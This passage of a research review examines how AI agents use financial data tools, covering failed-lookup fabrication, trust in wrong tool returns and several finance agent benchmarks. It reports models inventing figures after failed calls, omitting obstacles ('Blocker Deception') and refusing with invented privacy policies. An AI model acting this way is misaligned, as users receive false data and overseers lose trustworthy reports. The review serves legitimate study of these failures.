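3. It defines failure as the absence of a usable value for the question, and lists errors, empty results, nulls, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape.
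4. After the tool returns, the model writes the status line and then its answer on the next line.

With this addition, the number of dishonest replies fell from 97 to 6 (0.87%). The model improved on 92 items and got worse on one. The researchers compared five candidate instructions on half of the fictional systems and then ran the best one once on the other half, which makes it less likely that they merely fitted the wording to the test.

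Asking the model to verify what the tool returned worked less well. The rate was 4.51% when a verification instruction replaced the instruction to rely on the tool, and 6.54% when the prompt included both instructions.

Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the prompt gives the model a permitted reply when it finds a problem. A prompt that demands both a check and an answer provides no such reply if the check fails, while the status instruction allows the model to write `FAILED`. This explanation is plausible, but the status instruction also lists several of the failures in the test and requires the model to give a status before it writes any figure. Either of these features may account for part of the gain.

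The list does not mention old data, which matters for share prices, but the model still applied the general definition to most such cases. Only five of the original 97 dishonest replies remained dishonest, so at least 11 of the 16 involving old data must have improved.

The same instruction helped less when the researchers added it to the frameworks' own prompts. The dishonesty rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex, from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents, and from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI. The CrewAI figures cover half of the fictional systems.

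Developers can also use a simple text pattern to check each reply for the status line and hold back any reply that lacks `OK`. When the model declared a failure, the judge agreed that the reply was honest in at least 99.69% of cases. When the model left out the line, 45.8% to 49.1% of replies were fabrications, so a missing line is a warning sign. The pattern does not check the explanation that follows, and some replies correctly reported `FAILED` but gave a false reason for the failure.

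Every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore didn't measure how often the status line would make a model reject a good quote. A developer would need to measure this on valid results before using the line to block answers.

The tools were also artificial and gave fixed outputs, and the data came from invented internal systems instead of market feeds. Gemini 2.5 Flash had not learned a balance for an invented account in training, whereas most models have learned something about Apple's share price or earnings. When a lookup for a real company fails, a model can give a plausible figure from its training instead of reporting the failure.

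### When an empty result might be true

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) reports a far higher rate of fabrication, 56.6% of 396 valid runs. The experiment used 12 artificial business tools, including ones for account balances and transactions, and tested four kinds of failure, all returned with a success status. GPT-4o fabricated in 55.0% of its runs, GPT-4o mini in 53.8%, Llama 3.3 70B in 50.0% and Llama 3.1 8B in 74.6%.

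Much of the gap between this result and the 14.10% probably comes from how fabrication is defined. Singh counts a reply as fabrication if it presents the absence of data as a finding, as when the model wrote that no profile data was available for a user. Singh counts a reply that the model was unable to retrieve a profile as honest.

The distinction matters for financial records. If a user asks for Norvane's dividends this year and the tool returns a success status with an empty list, the company may have paid no dividend, or the lookup may have failed. The return is the same in both cases, so "Norvane paid no dividend" is a guess, while "the service returned no dividend records" is accurate either way. Only the data provider can remove the ambiguity, by using different returns for an empty record and a failed query.

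Singh then added a sentence about protecting privacy and confidential information to the prompt. Refusals that cited an invented policy rose from 1 of 396 runs (0.25%) to 15 of 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 involved medical records and none involved the financial tools. False claims of confidentiality look like a minor risk for public market data, though they could arise with client holdings, which none of the tools covered.

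The models in both experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones also leave failures out of their replies. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two tests, these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles, such as a missing file, unmentioned. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the name "Blocker Deception". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with a broken search tool, which is closer to a failed data service.

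A missing file normally produces an explicit error, so these omissions suggest that models may not report a failure in longer tasks even when they are told about it. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, the missing value was the whole answer, so a model could hide the failure only by inventing something. An agent preparing a report on 20 companies can skip one failed lookup and still produce a report that looks complete.

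### A wrong value that looks right

A status line would not prevent the error caused by Norvane's share split. The tool returns the outdated earnings of 4.82 dollars in the correct field and format with a success status, so the model would write `OK` and report a ratio of 10.0. A model that always uses the values its tool returns will pass on every such error, and only a test in which the tool returns false values can reveal this behavior.

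Researchers studied this problem in document search before they studied it in tools. *ClashEval*, published by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou in 2024, tests how models weigh their own knowledge against outside evidence. According to a summary by Sethi and colleagues, it found that altered search results can override a model's correct knowledge.

*MemToC* records separately whether the model's remembered answer and the tool's returned answer are correct. It tests five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 542 factual questions, mostly about people, dates and time zones.

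In the first step, the model answers each question without a tool. The prompt requires a best guess and does not allow "I don't know", because some models would otherwise decline most questions, leaving no answers to compare. In the second step, the model gets the same question along with a tool result, which may be a correct value, a wrong value, an error message or nothing. The wrong values are plausible. For a question about who played an officer in a television series, the tool returns the name of the actor who played a different officer in the same series. Wrong years are off by one to 15 years.

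Comparing both answers with the verified one gives four cases:

| Answer from memory | Tool's return | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give that answer |
| Right | Wrong | Keep its own answer |
| Wrong | Right | Adopt the return |
| Wrong | Wrong | Point out the conflict and decline to answer |

A model that always favors its memory, or always favors the tool, fails in at least one of the four cases. The next table gives the results, in percent, for the four models trained to follow instructions.

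| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong return | Adopted a right return over a wrong answer | Repeated a wrong return when both were wrong | Declined after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| gemma-2-9b | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 73.9 |

All four models used most of the values the tool returned, whether right or wrong. Two annotators read 120 replies written after the tool returned a wrong value, and found none that mentioned a conflict with the model's own knowledge. Sethi and colleagues likewise found that models rarely expressed doubt after failed lookups, where only one of 5,111 replies gave a value with a warning.

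The models' ranking changed with the wording of the instructions, so the table doesn't reliably show which one resists errors best. Even a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, kept its correct answer in only 21% of cases.

The evidence's label also affected some models' answers. When the researchers presented the same wrong value as a passage from a document search instead of a tool's output, Qwen2.5-7B repeated it 35 percentage points less often and Llama-3.1-8B 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear change. Document-search studies such as *ClashEval* may therefore understate how readily some models accept a value from an API.

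The last column of the table also qualifies the finding that models report signalled failures honestly. These models could answer from memory, and sometimes did so after an explicit error. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer in 89% of cases when the service was unavailable, but in only 43% after a timeout or a refused permission. The prompt allowed the models to use their own judgement, so answering from memory broke no rule. Doing so may help a user who wants an actor's name, but it would give an old figure to one who wants today's share price.

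### Why warnings backfire

*MemToC* tests three instructions telling the model that tools make mistakes. Each is one or two sentences long and is added after the tool's output.

The first instruction tells the model that tool outputs "may be wrong or stale" and should be weighed against its own knowledge. With this instruction, Llama-3.1-8B kept its own correct answers 13 percentage points more often but adopted correct tool outputs 7 points less often. The second instruction tells the model to trust its own knowledge whenever it is confident. With it, the model kept its correct answers 32 points more often and adopted correct tool outputs 9 points less often.

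Both instructions did more harm when the tool returned an error. The share of cases in which the model declined to answer fell by 61 percentage points with the warning and by 54 with the instruction to trust its own knowledge, probably because both encourage the model to answer from memory when the tool provides no answer. A developer who added such a warning to guard against incorrect quotes could therefore get more invented ones when the data service was down.

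The third instruction asks the model to state any discrepancy and to answer "unknown" if it can't tell which source is right. The model still declined to answer after errors, but it used correct values from the tool in only 24% of cases, down from 88%. Nearly all share-price quotes differ from what the model learned in training, so with this instruction it would withhold most of them.

Llama's results were typical. Models kept more right answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of four models and three instructions, but only three of these gains held under every wording of the prompt.

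Training can do better, though not reliably. The researchers trained the models on examples in which half of the tool's returns were right and half were wrong. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the desired answers, gemma-2-9b kept its own right answers 17.0 percentage points more often and adopted right returns 5.6 points more often. Mistral-7B kept its right answers 41.8 points more often but adopted right returns 27.6 points less often, so it had mostly learned to reject the tool's returns. Qwen2.5-7B kept its right answers no more often than before. It adopted right returns 5.9 points more often, but it also repeated wrong returns 5.5 points more often when its own answer was also wrong, so it had become more likely to follow the tool whether or not the tool was right.

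### Errors that a model could notice

The wrong values in *MemToC* contain no sign of error, so a model needs prior knowledge to reject them. Other experiments give the model more information for detecting errors.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, cut off recorded agent runs partway, added a faulty call and let the agent continue. In one version, the call contained a wrong parameter value. The equivalent in finance is a request with another company's ticker, which returns a valid quote for the wrong company. An agent can catch this error by comparing its call with the question.

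When the call contained a wrong value, the share of completed tasks fell by 2.4 percentage points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for InternLM2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.6 points, almost the same as the 72-billion-parameter version. Larger models handled some other faults much better than smaller ones. When the call had an empty parameter, for example, Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.3 points and Qwen2.5-72B lost 0.2.

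Xiong and colleagues conclude that agents blindly trust what the tool returns and carry on. This conclusion fits the pattern in the results, but completion rates alone can't show whether an agent missed the error or noticed it and failed to fix it. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that each require a chain of calls to simulated tools, 58 of which are financial. At a chosen point in the chain, a tool returns either an explicit error or output that has a valid structure but makes no sense, such as a negative stock count. The fault either affects one call or persists.

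A model counted as recovering from a fault if it retried after a temporary fault, switched to another tool, or stopped when the task had become impossible. The table gives the average rates of recovery after a fault when the prompt warned that tools might fail.

| Type of fault | Fault affects one call (%) | Fault persists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4 | 38.1 |
| Wrong output without an error | 27.7 | 17.6 |

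On average, recovery was 37 percentage points lower when the tool gave no error. Many of the injected outputs were self-contradictory, lacked necessary fields or described something physically impossible, so the models often had enough information to spot the fault. The outdated record for Norvane would be harder to catch, because earnings of $4.82 per share are possible.

Warnings helped these models more than they helped the small models in *MemToC*. When a wrong output affected a single call, a warning raised the share of tasks completed from 6.75% to 43.25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 5.75% to 27.75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both completed over 70% of tasks when nothing went wrong. In the prompt, the models were also told not to replace a tool's result with their own knowledge, which may have prevented the reliance on memory seen in *MemToC*. They were told to judge whether the data was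 coherent, which they could do without knowing the answer.

Among the open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 17.9 points in completion of ordinary tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery.

### Surprising prices and wrong prices

A share price can fall by 40% in a day, and a model that rejects surprising values would fail a user who asks for the new price that evening. But if the model accepts every value, it would also report a false 50% fall when a data service mishandles a share split.

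The balance depends on how often the service is right when it disagrees with the model. Suppose that one of the two is always right, and let *p* be the share of disagreements in which it is the service. If the model adopts right returns at the rate *f* and keeps its own right answers at the rate *r*, its accuracy in these disagreements is:

accuracy = *p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

The warning in *MemToC* lowered *f* by 7 points and raised *r* by 13 on Llama-3.1-8B. These effects cancel out when 7*p* = 13(1 − *p*), or *p* = 0.65, so the warning improves accuracy only if the service is wrong in more than 35% of disagreements. For the instruction to trust confident knowledge, the threshold is 22%. If a quote service were right in 99% of disagreements, the warning would reduce accuracy by about 7 points and the instruction to trust confident knowledge would reduce it by about 9.

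Even this calculation overstates how reliable the model's memory is, because a remembered share price is out of date whether or not the service's quote is right. If the service returns a bad price, both sources are usually wrong, and keeping the model's own answer would only replace one error with another.

A model's memory can give it reason to doubt a live price but can't supply a replacement value. This supports the rule in *ToolFailBench*'s finance prompt, which tells the model to report the value first and then add any doubts. The rule avoids the losses from answering "unknown", but models almost never add doubts unprompted, as illustrated by the 120 replies in *MemToC* that expressed none.

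### What a second data source would add

A second market-data service offers a better comparison than the model's memory because its price is also current. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two services returns a wrong price for 1% of requests and that their errors are independent. Both would be wrong for about one request in 10,000. They would disagree for about 2% of requests, and a person or program would have to decide which price to use.

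This calculation assumes that the two services make errors independently, which may not be true. If both buy their records from the same supplier, an error by the supplier will appear in both, and they will agree on a wrong value.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who included tasks in which another tool could do the same job. Models recovered best when they could directly substitute one tool for another, and less well when the task had only one possible path or several interacting ones. The researchers tested whether a model would switch tools after a fault, but not whether it would compare the values two tools returned. To switch, a model must first suspect the original value, and the models seldom did so without an explicit error. A harness that always queries both services would not rely on the model to suspect a wrong value.

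When two services disagree, the difference alone does not show which value is wrong. If one gives Norvane's earnings as 4.82 dollars per share and the other gives 2.41, the ratio of exactly two suggests a share split, and a record of the split would show which figure is current. Two services can also differ when neither has made a mistake, for example because one quote is 15 minutes old or comes from another exchange. The values are comparable only if they are for the same time, currency and exchange and treat splits the same way.

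## Benchmarks that run whole tasks on financial data services

Most of the experiments with controlled returns gave a model one question and a few tools. An assistant in a finance application may have to choose among hundreds of endpoints (the separate functions a data service offers), many of which look alike. Financial Modeling Prep, a commercial data provider, has one tool for income statements and another for the growth of the items in them. To find Norvane's annual earnings, a model has to choose the right tool as well as the right company and period.

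Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each of seven calls had an independent 95% chance of being right, all seven would be right only 70% of the time. Agents can do better by noticing a bad call and correcting it, but an unnoticed early mistake can make every later step wrong. For example, an agent that starts with the wrong ticker for Norvane will fetch valid prices and earnings for another company.

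### Choosing tools and using their data

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 800 tasks in 34 categories, including valuation, trading and currencies. The models could call 247 Financial Modeling Prep tools through MCP. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each produced a candidate trace, and an LLM judge picked the best one as the reference. Financial experts then reviewed all 800 references and sent faulty ones back to a model for correction.

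The benchmark has nine metrics. Software calculates three of them: the F1 score for tool choice, step efficiency and redundancy. An LLM judge gives marks from 1 to 5 for the other six, which cover the relevance of the calls, their logical order, progress towards an answer, use of the returned information, factual correctness and overall answer quality.

F1 combines precision, the share of the model's tools that appear in the reference trace, with recall, the share of the reference tools that the model called:

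F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference for Norvane's price-earnings ratio uses a quote tool and an earnings tool, and the model calls both plus a company-profile tool. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. F1 measures only which tools the model calls, so a model that requests the wrong year from the right tool can still score well.

The table shows six of the 13 models. Tool F1, the two efficiency scores and the overall score have a maximum of 1, and the other columns are average marks out of 5.

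| Model | Tool F1 | Step efficiency | Redundancy | Use of information | Correctness | Answer quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.896 | 0.926 | 0.997 | 3.23 | 2.65 | 3.34 | 0.788 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.804 | 0.966 | 0.994 | 2.89 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 0.737 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 0.735 | 0.995 | 2.68 | 2.36 | 2.71 | 0.688 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.687 | 0.656 | 0.987 | 1.85 | 1.61 | 2.10 | 0.585 |
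| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.437 | 0.939 | 0.998 | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 0.508 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.109 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.03 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.412 |

Claude Opus 4.6's tool choices were similar to those in the references, but its average mark for using the returned information was only 3.23. The judge's instructions define a 3 as using some of the data but missing key points. The correctness column, which Cao and colleagues call a "pass rate", is also an average mark, so 2.65 does not mean that the model passed 53% of the tasks. A 3 for correctness means a partially correct answer, and GPT-5.4 had the highest average at 3.00.

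GPT-5.4 was correct more often than Claude Opus 4.6 but received a lower mark for using the data, so the marks for correctness and data use measure different things.

The difference between 0.896 and 2.65 also doesn't simply measure how much goes wrong after the call. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the candidate references, so the F1 score partly rewards each of them for making its usual choices. The correctness marks depend on how the researchers selected the tasks. One of the three models attempted each of 15,095 queries, and the researchers took 45% of the test tasks from the failed attempts and 55% from the successful ones. A different mix would have produced different averages. The marks also depend on the judge. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, Claude Opus 4.6's correctness mark fell from 2.65 to 1.93, although the ranking of the models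 hardly changed.

All 13 models still show the weakness in using data, under both judges. It is largest in tasks that require reasoning over several pieces of retrieved data. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.62 overall on these tasks, compared with 0.87 on tasks about currencies and alternative assets.

### Perfect efficiency with hardly any calls

Qwen-3.5-9B came last overall but had perfect scores for efficiency. The formulas explain why:

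step efficiency = min(turns in the reference / turns by the model, 1)

redundancy score = 1 − (duplicate calls / all calls)

If the reference takes five turns and a model stops after one without finishing, the model's step efficiency is min(5/1, 1), or 1. A model that makes a single call can't duplicate it, so its redundancy score is also 1. Neither formula measures whether the model found the data. Cao and colleagues report that the weakest models looked efficient because they called very few tools, or the wrong ones.

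These scores also raise the overall score, which is the average of all nine metrics after the judge's marks are divided by 5. The lowest mark is 1, which becomes 0.2. A run with one useless call and the lowest mark on everything else would score (0 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.2) / 9, or about 0.36. Qwen-3.5-9B scored 0.412, only slightly higher. A developer who compared models on cost and speed alone could choose one that answers from memory.

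### What training on recorded runs improved

Cao and colleagues also built a training set of 8,196 recorded runs and used it to train two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each training example offered 30 tools: the ones used in the recorded run, others with similar descriptions, and others picked at random.

After supervised fine-tuning on recorded runs, the models were trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of runs to make the better one more likely. In each pair, the better run was a reference and the worse one was the model's own attempt. The table shows the results for the larger model.

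| Measure | Original | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool F1 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Runs without a final answer | 32.1% | 43.9% | 5.8% |
| Answer quality (1 to 5) | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.71 |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the F1 score but slightly lowered answer quality, because the model more often stopped before giving an answer. Preference training mostly fixed this, but it improved the answers themselves less than the table suggests. The judge's instructions give a missing answer a score of 1. Assuming missing answers were scored this way, the average for completed answers rose from about 2.5 originally to 2.7 after fine-tuning and 2.8 after preference training. Each version of the model completed a different set of tasks, so these averages are not strictly comparable, but they indicate that most of the quality gain from preference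 training came from the model giving an answer more often.

The smaller model learned to choose tools almost as well. Fine-tuning raised its F1 score from 0.22 to 0.58. Preference training then lowered its answer quality from 2.52 to 2.35. The model made more calls, 7.0 per task instead of 5.8, and the returned data often filled its context before it could answer.

The best trained version averaged less than 3 for answer quality, so better tool choice did not make its answers reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both selected the preference pairs and graded the benchmark's main results, so it is unclear how much the preference training taught the model to suit that judge.

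### Valid calls that fetch stale data

A call can be correctly formed and run without an error but still fetch data that is too old for the question. Lu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the "current" exchange rate and an agent that calls a tool that provides one snapshot a day. Even if the agent copies the rate perfectly, the user gets a figure that is hours old.

*FinToolBench* checks for this kind of error. It has 295 questions, of which 166 led to a single tool call and 129 to several. Its 760 tools come from RapidAPI, a marketplace for data services, and AkShare, an open-source library for financial data. For each question, a search program picks the 20 most relevant tools, and the agent can make up to five rounds of calls.

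The check for stale data has three steps:

1. A language model labels every tool by how often its data changes: in real time, daily, when a company files a report, on a fixed schedule, or hardly ever.
2. After a run, an LLM judge decides whether each call suits the time sensitivity of the question.
3. If any call does not, the whole question counts as a timeliness mismatch.

Similar checks cover intent and market domain. The intent check separates tools that supply information from those that give advice or carry out transactions. A domain mismatch occurs, for example, when an agent uses a stock-market tool for a question about a cryptocurrency.

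The first column of figures in the table shows percentages of all questions. The next two show percentages of only the questions in which the model called a tool, and the score is the average credit for the final answer.

| Model | Called a tool (%) | Last call succeeded (%) | Timeliness mismatch (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.1 | 33.9 | 33.1 | 42.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 65.1 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 39.6 |
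| GLM-4.7-Flash | 44.1 | 47.7 | 46.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7 | 61.8 | 35.3 | 23.0 |

Between 33% and 46% of the questions with tool calls involved data of the wrong age, depending on the model. For Doubao-Seed-1.6, including the labels in the tool descriptions reduced the rate from 41.1% to 34.4%, so part of the problem was missing information about how fresh each tool's data was.

The rates don't show how many users would have received an old figure, because one unsuitable call counts as a mismatch even if the agent then made a better call and used its result. The rates can also miss old data, because the label describes how often a tool's data normally changes. A real-time quote service that returns last week's price because of a fault keeps its label, and the judge could notice the error only from a timestamp in the returned data.

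The intent check is harder to interpret. Its mismatch rates ran from 50.0% to 72.3%, although the questions called for information and analysis, not trades. The judge was told to check whether the tool's intent matches what the question requires, so it might record a mismatch when an agent asked to assess a fund's risk makes a harmless lookup of the fund's data.

The published figures also show that all four models earned more than half of their credit on questions where the agent made no call or its last call failed. An earlier call may have supplied the data in some of these runs, and at least one question refers to data in its own text. The researchers tried to exclude questions that a model could answer from memory, but a correct answer in this benchmark still does not establish that the model read the returned data correctly.

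### Grading only the choice of tools

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FinMCP-Bench*, started from 10,000 logs of an investment assistant in the app of Yingmi Fund, a Chinese fund company. Their 613 samples involve 65 financial tools that run through MCP. There are three types:

- 145 single-tool samples, each of which needs one call
- 249 multi-tool samples, with an average of 7.32 calls in answer to one request
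- 219 multi-turn samples, in which the user and the assistant exchange several messages

The single-tool samples come from real conversations. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the multi-turn samples and many of the multi-tool ones, and financial experts reviewed all of them.

The metrics in *FinMCP-Bench* score a model's tool calls, not its final answer. Precision, recall and F1 compare the names of the tools the model called with those in the reference. The exact match rate is stricter and also requires the calls to be arranged in the same steps. None of these metrics compares the arguments, so a quote request for the wrong company counts as correct. Because the final answer is not scored, a run in which the model received Norvane's price of 48.20 dollars and reported 41.00 would also count as correct. The researchers explain that requests for financial research and advice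 are open-ended and have no standard answer.

Of the six models tested, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking had the best overall F1 score, 64.27%. Its exact match rate was 60.00% on single-tool samples, 10.62% on multi-tool samples and 3.08% on multi-turn samples. The fall shows that a model rarely reproduces a long reference sequence, but a different sequence can lead to the same correct data. The metric may also favour the Qwen3 family, since a Qwen3 model of the same size produced many of the references.

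### Databases compared with documents and web search

A benchmark must test agents with more than one set of tools to show how much accuracy depends on how they get the data. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) gave agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same 500 questions, each about a single value such as a company's inventories at the end of a given year. In one condition the agents could only search the web. In the other they could also query a database from Daloopa, a financial data company, through three MCP tools that find a company, find a data series and fetch its values. The table gives accuracy with each model's reasoning mode on.

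| Model | Web search only (%) | Web search and database (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2 | 90.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8 | 89.2 |

With the database, the three agents were almost equally accurate. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 was far less accurate than the other two, mainly because its search tool returned only short extracts from web pages and because the model gave up on 55% of the questions, sometimes after the correct value had appeared in its search results. The other agents could open whole pages and filings. The 71-point difference therefore reflects both the model and its search tool, and a better search tool might remove much of it.

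The test favoured the database in one respect, because Daloopa supplied both the database and the reference answers. An agent that found a differently defined figure in a filing would have been marked wrong. Kim and Huang also work for Daloopa. The results with the database are still good evidence of how agents handle a structured source, because the database was known to contain the correct value.

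Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, connected GPT-4o mini to company data from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) through 11 MCP tools. They tested it on questions from FinDER, which other researchers had written for systems that search company reports. The model's accuracy was 69.7% on the 990 questions about financial figures and 50% on the other 4,713, many of which concern strategy, risk or other qualitative topics.

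The paper's highest figure, 80.4%, covers 204 questions about financial figures that required several kinds of calculation and for which the tools returned data the judge considered relevant. Excluding cases with irrelevant data removes many failed lookups, so the 80.4% is closer to a measure of how well the model used good data. It is a poor estimate of how often a user would get a correct answer, because users also encounter failed lookups.

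GPT-4o mini graded its own answers, which makes all of these figures less reliable. The researchers also did not test a document-search system on the same questions, so the study can't show that using a data service is more accurate than searching reports.

A FinDER question can leave out the year because it was written for one company report, which makes the year clear. A database holds data for many years, so a question about Norvane's revenue growth has a different answer for each year. If the model picks a different year from the reference answer, it can report the data faithfully and still be marked wrong. This may explain why answers about financial figures averaged 90.4% for agreement with the returned data but 69.7% for accuracy. Differences between LSEG's definitions and those in the companies' reports could have the same effect.

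### Scoring by the final answer

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) let agents choose their own steps and graded their final answers. Financial experts wrote 537 questions about US company filings, along with reference answers. The agents could search the web and the SEC's database of filings. The researchers split each reference answer into separate points, and an LLM judge checked whether the agent's answer contained each point and whether it contradicted the reference. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 46.8%.

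This approach measures what a user cares about and accepts any valid way of getting it. But it gives the same credit for a figure the agent remembered as for one it looked up. The experts reduced this risk by focusing on documents from 2024 onwards, which most of the models had not seen in training.

Vals AI, the company that maintains the benchmark, has since made it harder. Its *Finance Agent v2* (June 2026) has 927 questions and adds a calculator and a tool for past share prices. Some points in each reference are "dealbreakers", and an answer that misses one gets no credit. Otherwise it earns partial credit for the points it contains. No model exceeded 58% under this rule, or 46% when every point had to be right. The best scores were above 70% for earnings analysis but 23% for financial modelling, in which an early error carries through a long calculation.

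According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on version 2.1 as of 19 November 2026, with 69.47%. Gemini 4 Neon followed with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. Meta's Muse Ember scored 63.83% at $0.06 per task, compared with $4.83 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Models' scores on Vals AI's *Finance Agent* can be meaningfully compared only within one version of the benchmark, so the rise from 46.8% to 69.47% does not measure progress on a single test. In May 2026, the top score on version 1.1 was 64.37%. A month later, the top score on version 2 was lower, at 57.86%, because the questions were harder and the rounding rules stricter.

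### Reference answers that go out of date

A reference answer to "What is Norvane's price-earnings ratio?" is correct only until the share price moves. If a benchmark stores 20.0 and an agent correctly reports 20.6 the next day, a judge who relies on the stored answer will mark that agent wrong but would pass an agent that found the old ratio in a news article.

The simplest remedy is to put a date in the question. Kim and Huang ask about stated fiscal periods, and Bigeard and colleagues rely on published filings. This works well for reported figures, but they can still change when a company restates its accounts or splits its shares. After Norvane's split, for example, the reference answer for its annual earnings per share would have to change from $4.82 to $2.41. Questions about past periods are also a weak test of whether an agent can report today's price.

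*FinToolBench* gives every model the same stored returns, so a successful run only shows that the agent can handle an old copy of the data. Its timeliness check partly makes up for this, because it compares the type of tool with the question and needs no reference value.

*FinMCP-Bench* grades only the choice of tools, so later price changes do not affect its scores, but it also can't detect a wrong price in the answer. Experts rated the freshness of the data when they reviewed the samples.

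*FinTrace* is more exposed to data changes because it compares final answers with stored references, while its tools connect to a commercial provider that keeps updating its data. On a question about current data, a model tested months later could lose marks for a correct, up-to-date answer. Other researchers can still regrade the recorded runs using the data the models received.

A tester could also calculate the reference during the test by querying the same service as the agent, so that both values are equally current. But if the service had not yet restated Norvane's earnings after the split, the reference and the agent's answer would both be 10.0, and the test would record a success. The tester would need an independent source to detect the error.

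### What can lie behind a low score

As with Norvane's ratio of 17.0, a wrong final answer does not show whether the agent misread the data the API returned, skipped the call, queried the wrong period or received an old price.

Kim and Huang provide the most detailed evidence on how often each cause occurs. They traced all 46 errors made by their most accurate agent, Claude Opus 4.5 with the database. The agent queried the wrong period in 29 cases (63%) and chose the wrong data series in nine, such as gross instead of net production. Seven errors had other causes, including poor searches and picking a year-to-date value instead of a quarterly one, and one concerned a minus sign. Therefore, at most eight of the 500 answers were wrong because the agent fetched the right record but misread it.

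Many of the period errors came from the database's conventions. Daloopa labels a fiscal year by the calendar year in which it starts, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 is 2022. The agent asked for 2023, as many companies would label it, and received a valid figure for the following year. The tool descriptions did not mention the convention. Another question was about the revenue forecast that the software company Domo had published in March 2021 for the next quarter. The database stored forecasts under the period in which the company announced them, but the agent searched under the quarter being forecast and found a later forecast of 60 million dollars instead of the correct 56.5 million. Better tool descriptions could prevent such errors without changing the model.

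This breakdown applies to simple questions about single values, but longer tasks can fail in other ways. In a test by Lu and colleagues, an agent had to find Nike's three-year average cost of goods sold as a percentage of revenue. The tools did not supply the necessary accounts, so the agent subtracted a gross margin of 38.6% from 100 and answered 61.4%. The subtraction was right, but the correct answer was 55.1%. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) likewise found that leading models often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs. The benchmark has 21 private equity and investment banking tasks, which take a professional 27 hours on average, and the best model tested met 57.6% of the grading criteria.

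An answer can lose marks when its figures are right. One question in *Finance Agent v2* was whether the health insurer Centene had owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and what share of premiums it had spent on medical care. The model gave shares of 86.2% and 91.9% and lost no marks for either. Its answer was that some of Centene's regional plans had owed rebates but the company as a whole had not, while the reference answer was that Centene had owed none. The model's answer scored 60%, and the lost marks came from a disagreement over what the question meant.

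The *FinTrace* score for using information comes closer to measuring misreading, but it combines three faults: ignoring the returned data, misinterpreting it and leaving out important parts. To isolate misreading, a tester has to know what data the model received. Kate and colleagues gave every model the same returned data. In a whole task, each agent collects different data, so a tester can instead compare every claim in the answer with that agent's own trace.

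## Checking each number against company filings

In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares of the video-game publisher Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022. They told the model to include affiliated firms that report part of the group's holdings. The model answered 256 and cited a report filed with the SEC. The report contains that number, but it is one member firm's holding. The group held 2,854,645 shares.

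A program that searches the source for the number would find 256 and accept the answer. Comparing the answer with the reference answer would show that it is wrong but not why, and the fix depends on the cause. Having code copy the value prevents copying errors, but if the code reads the wrong firm's report, it would still return 256.

Zhu and colleagues call this kind of error "right number, wrong account". Their benchmark, published in October 2026, has separate labels for whether a number matches its source and whether it refers to what the answer claims. Earlier systems such as FinGround and VeriFin also check what a number refers to, but combine both checks into a single label.

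### Why a matching number proves little

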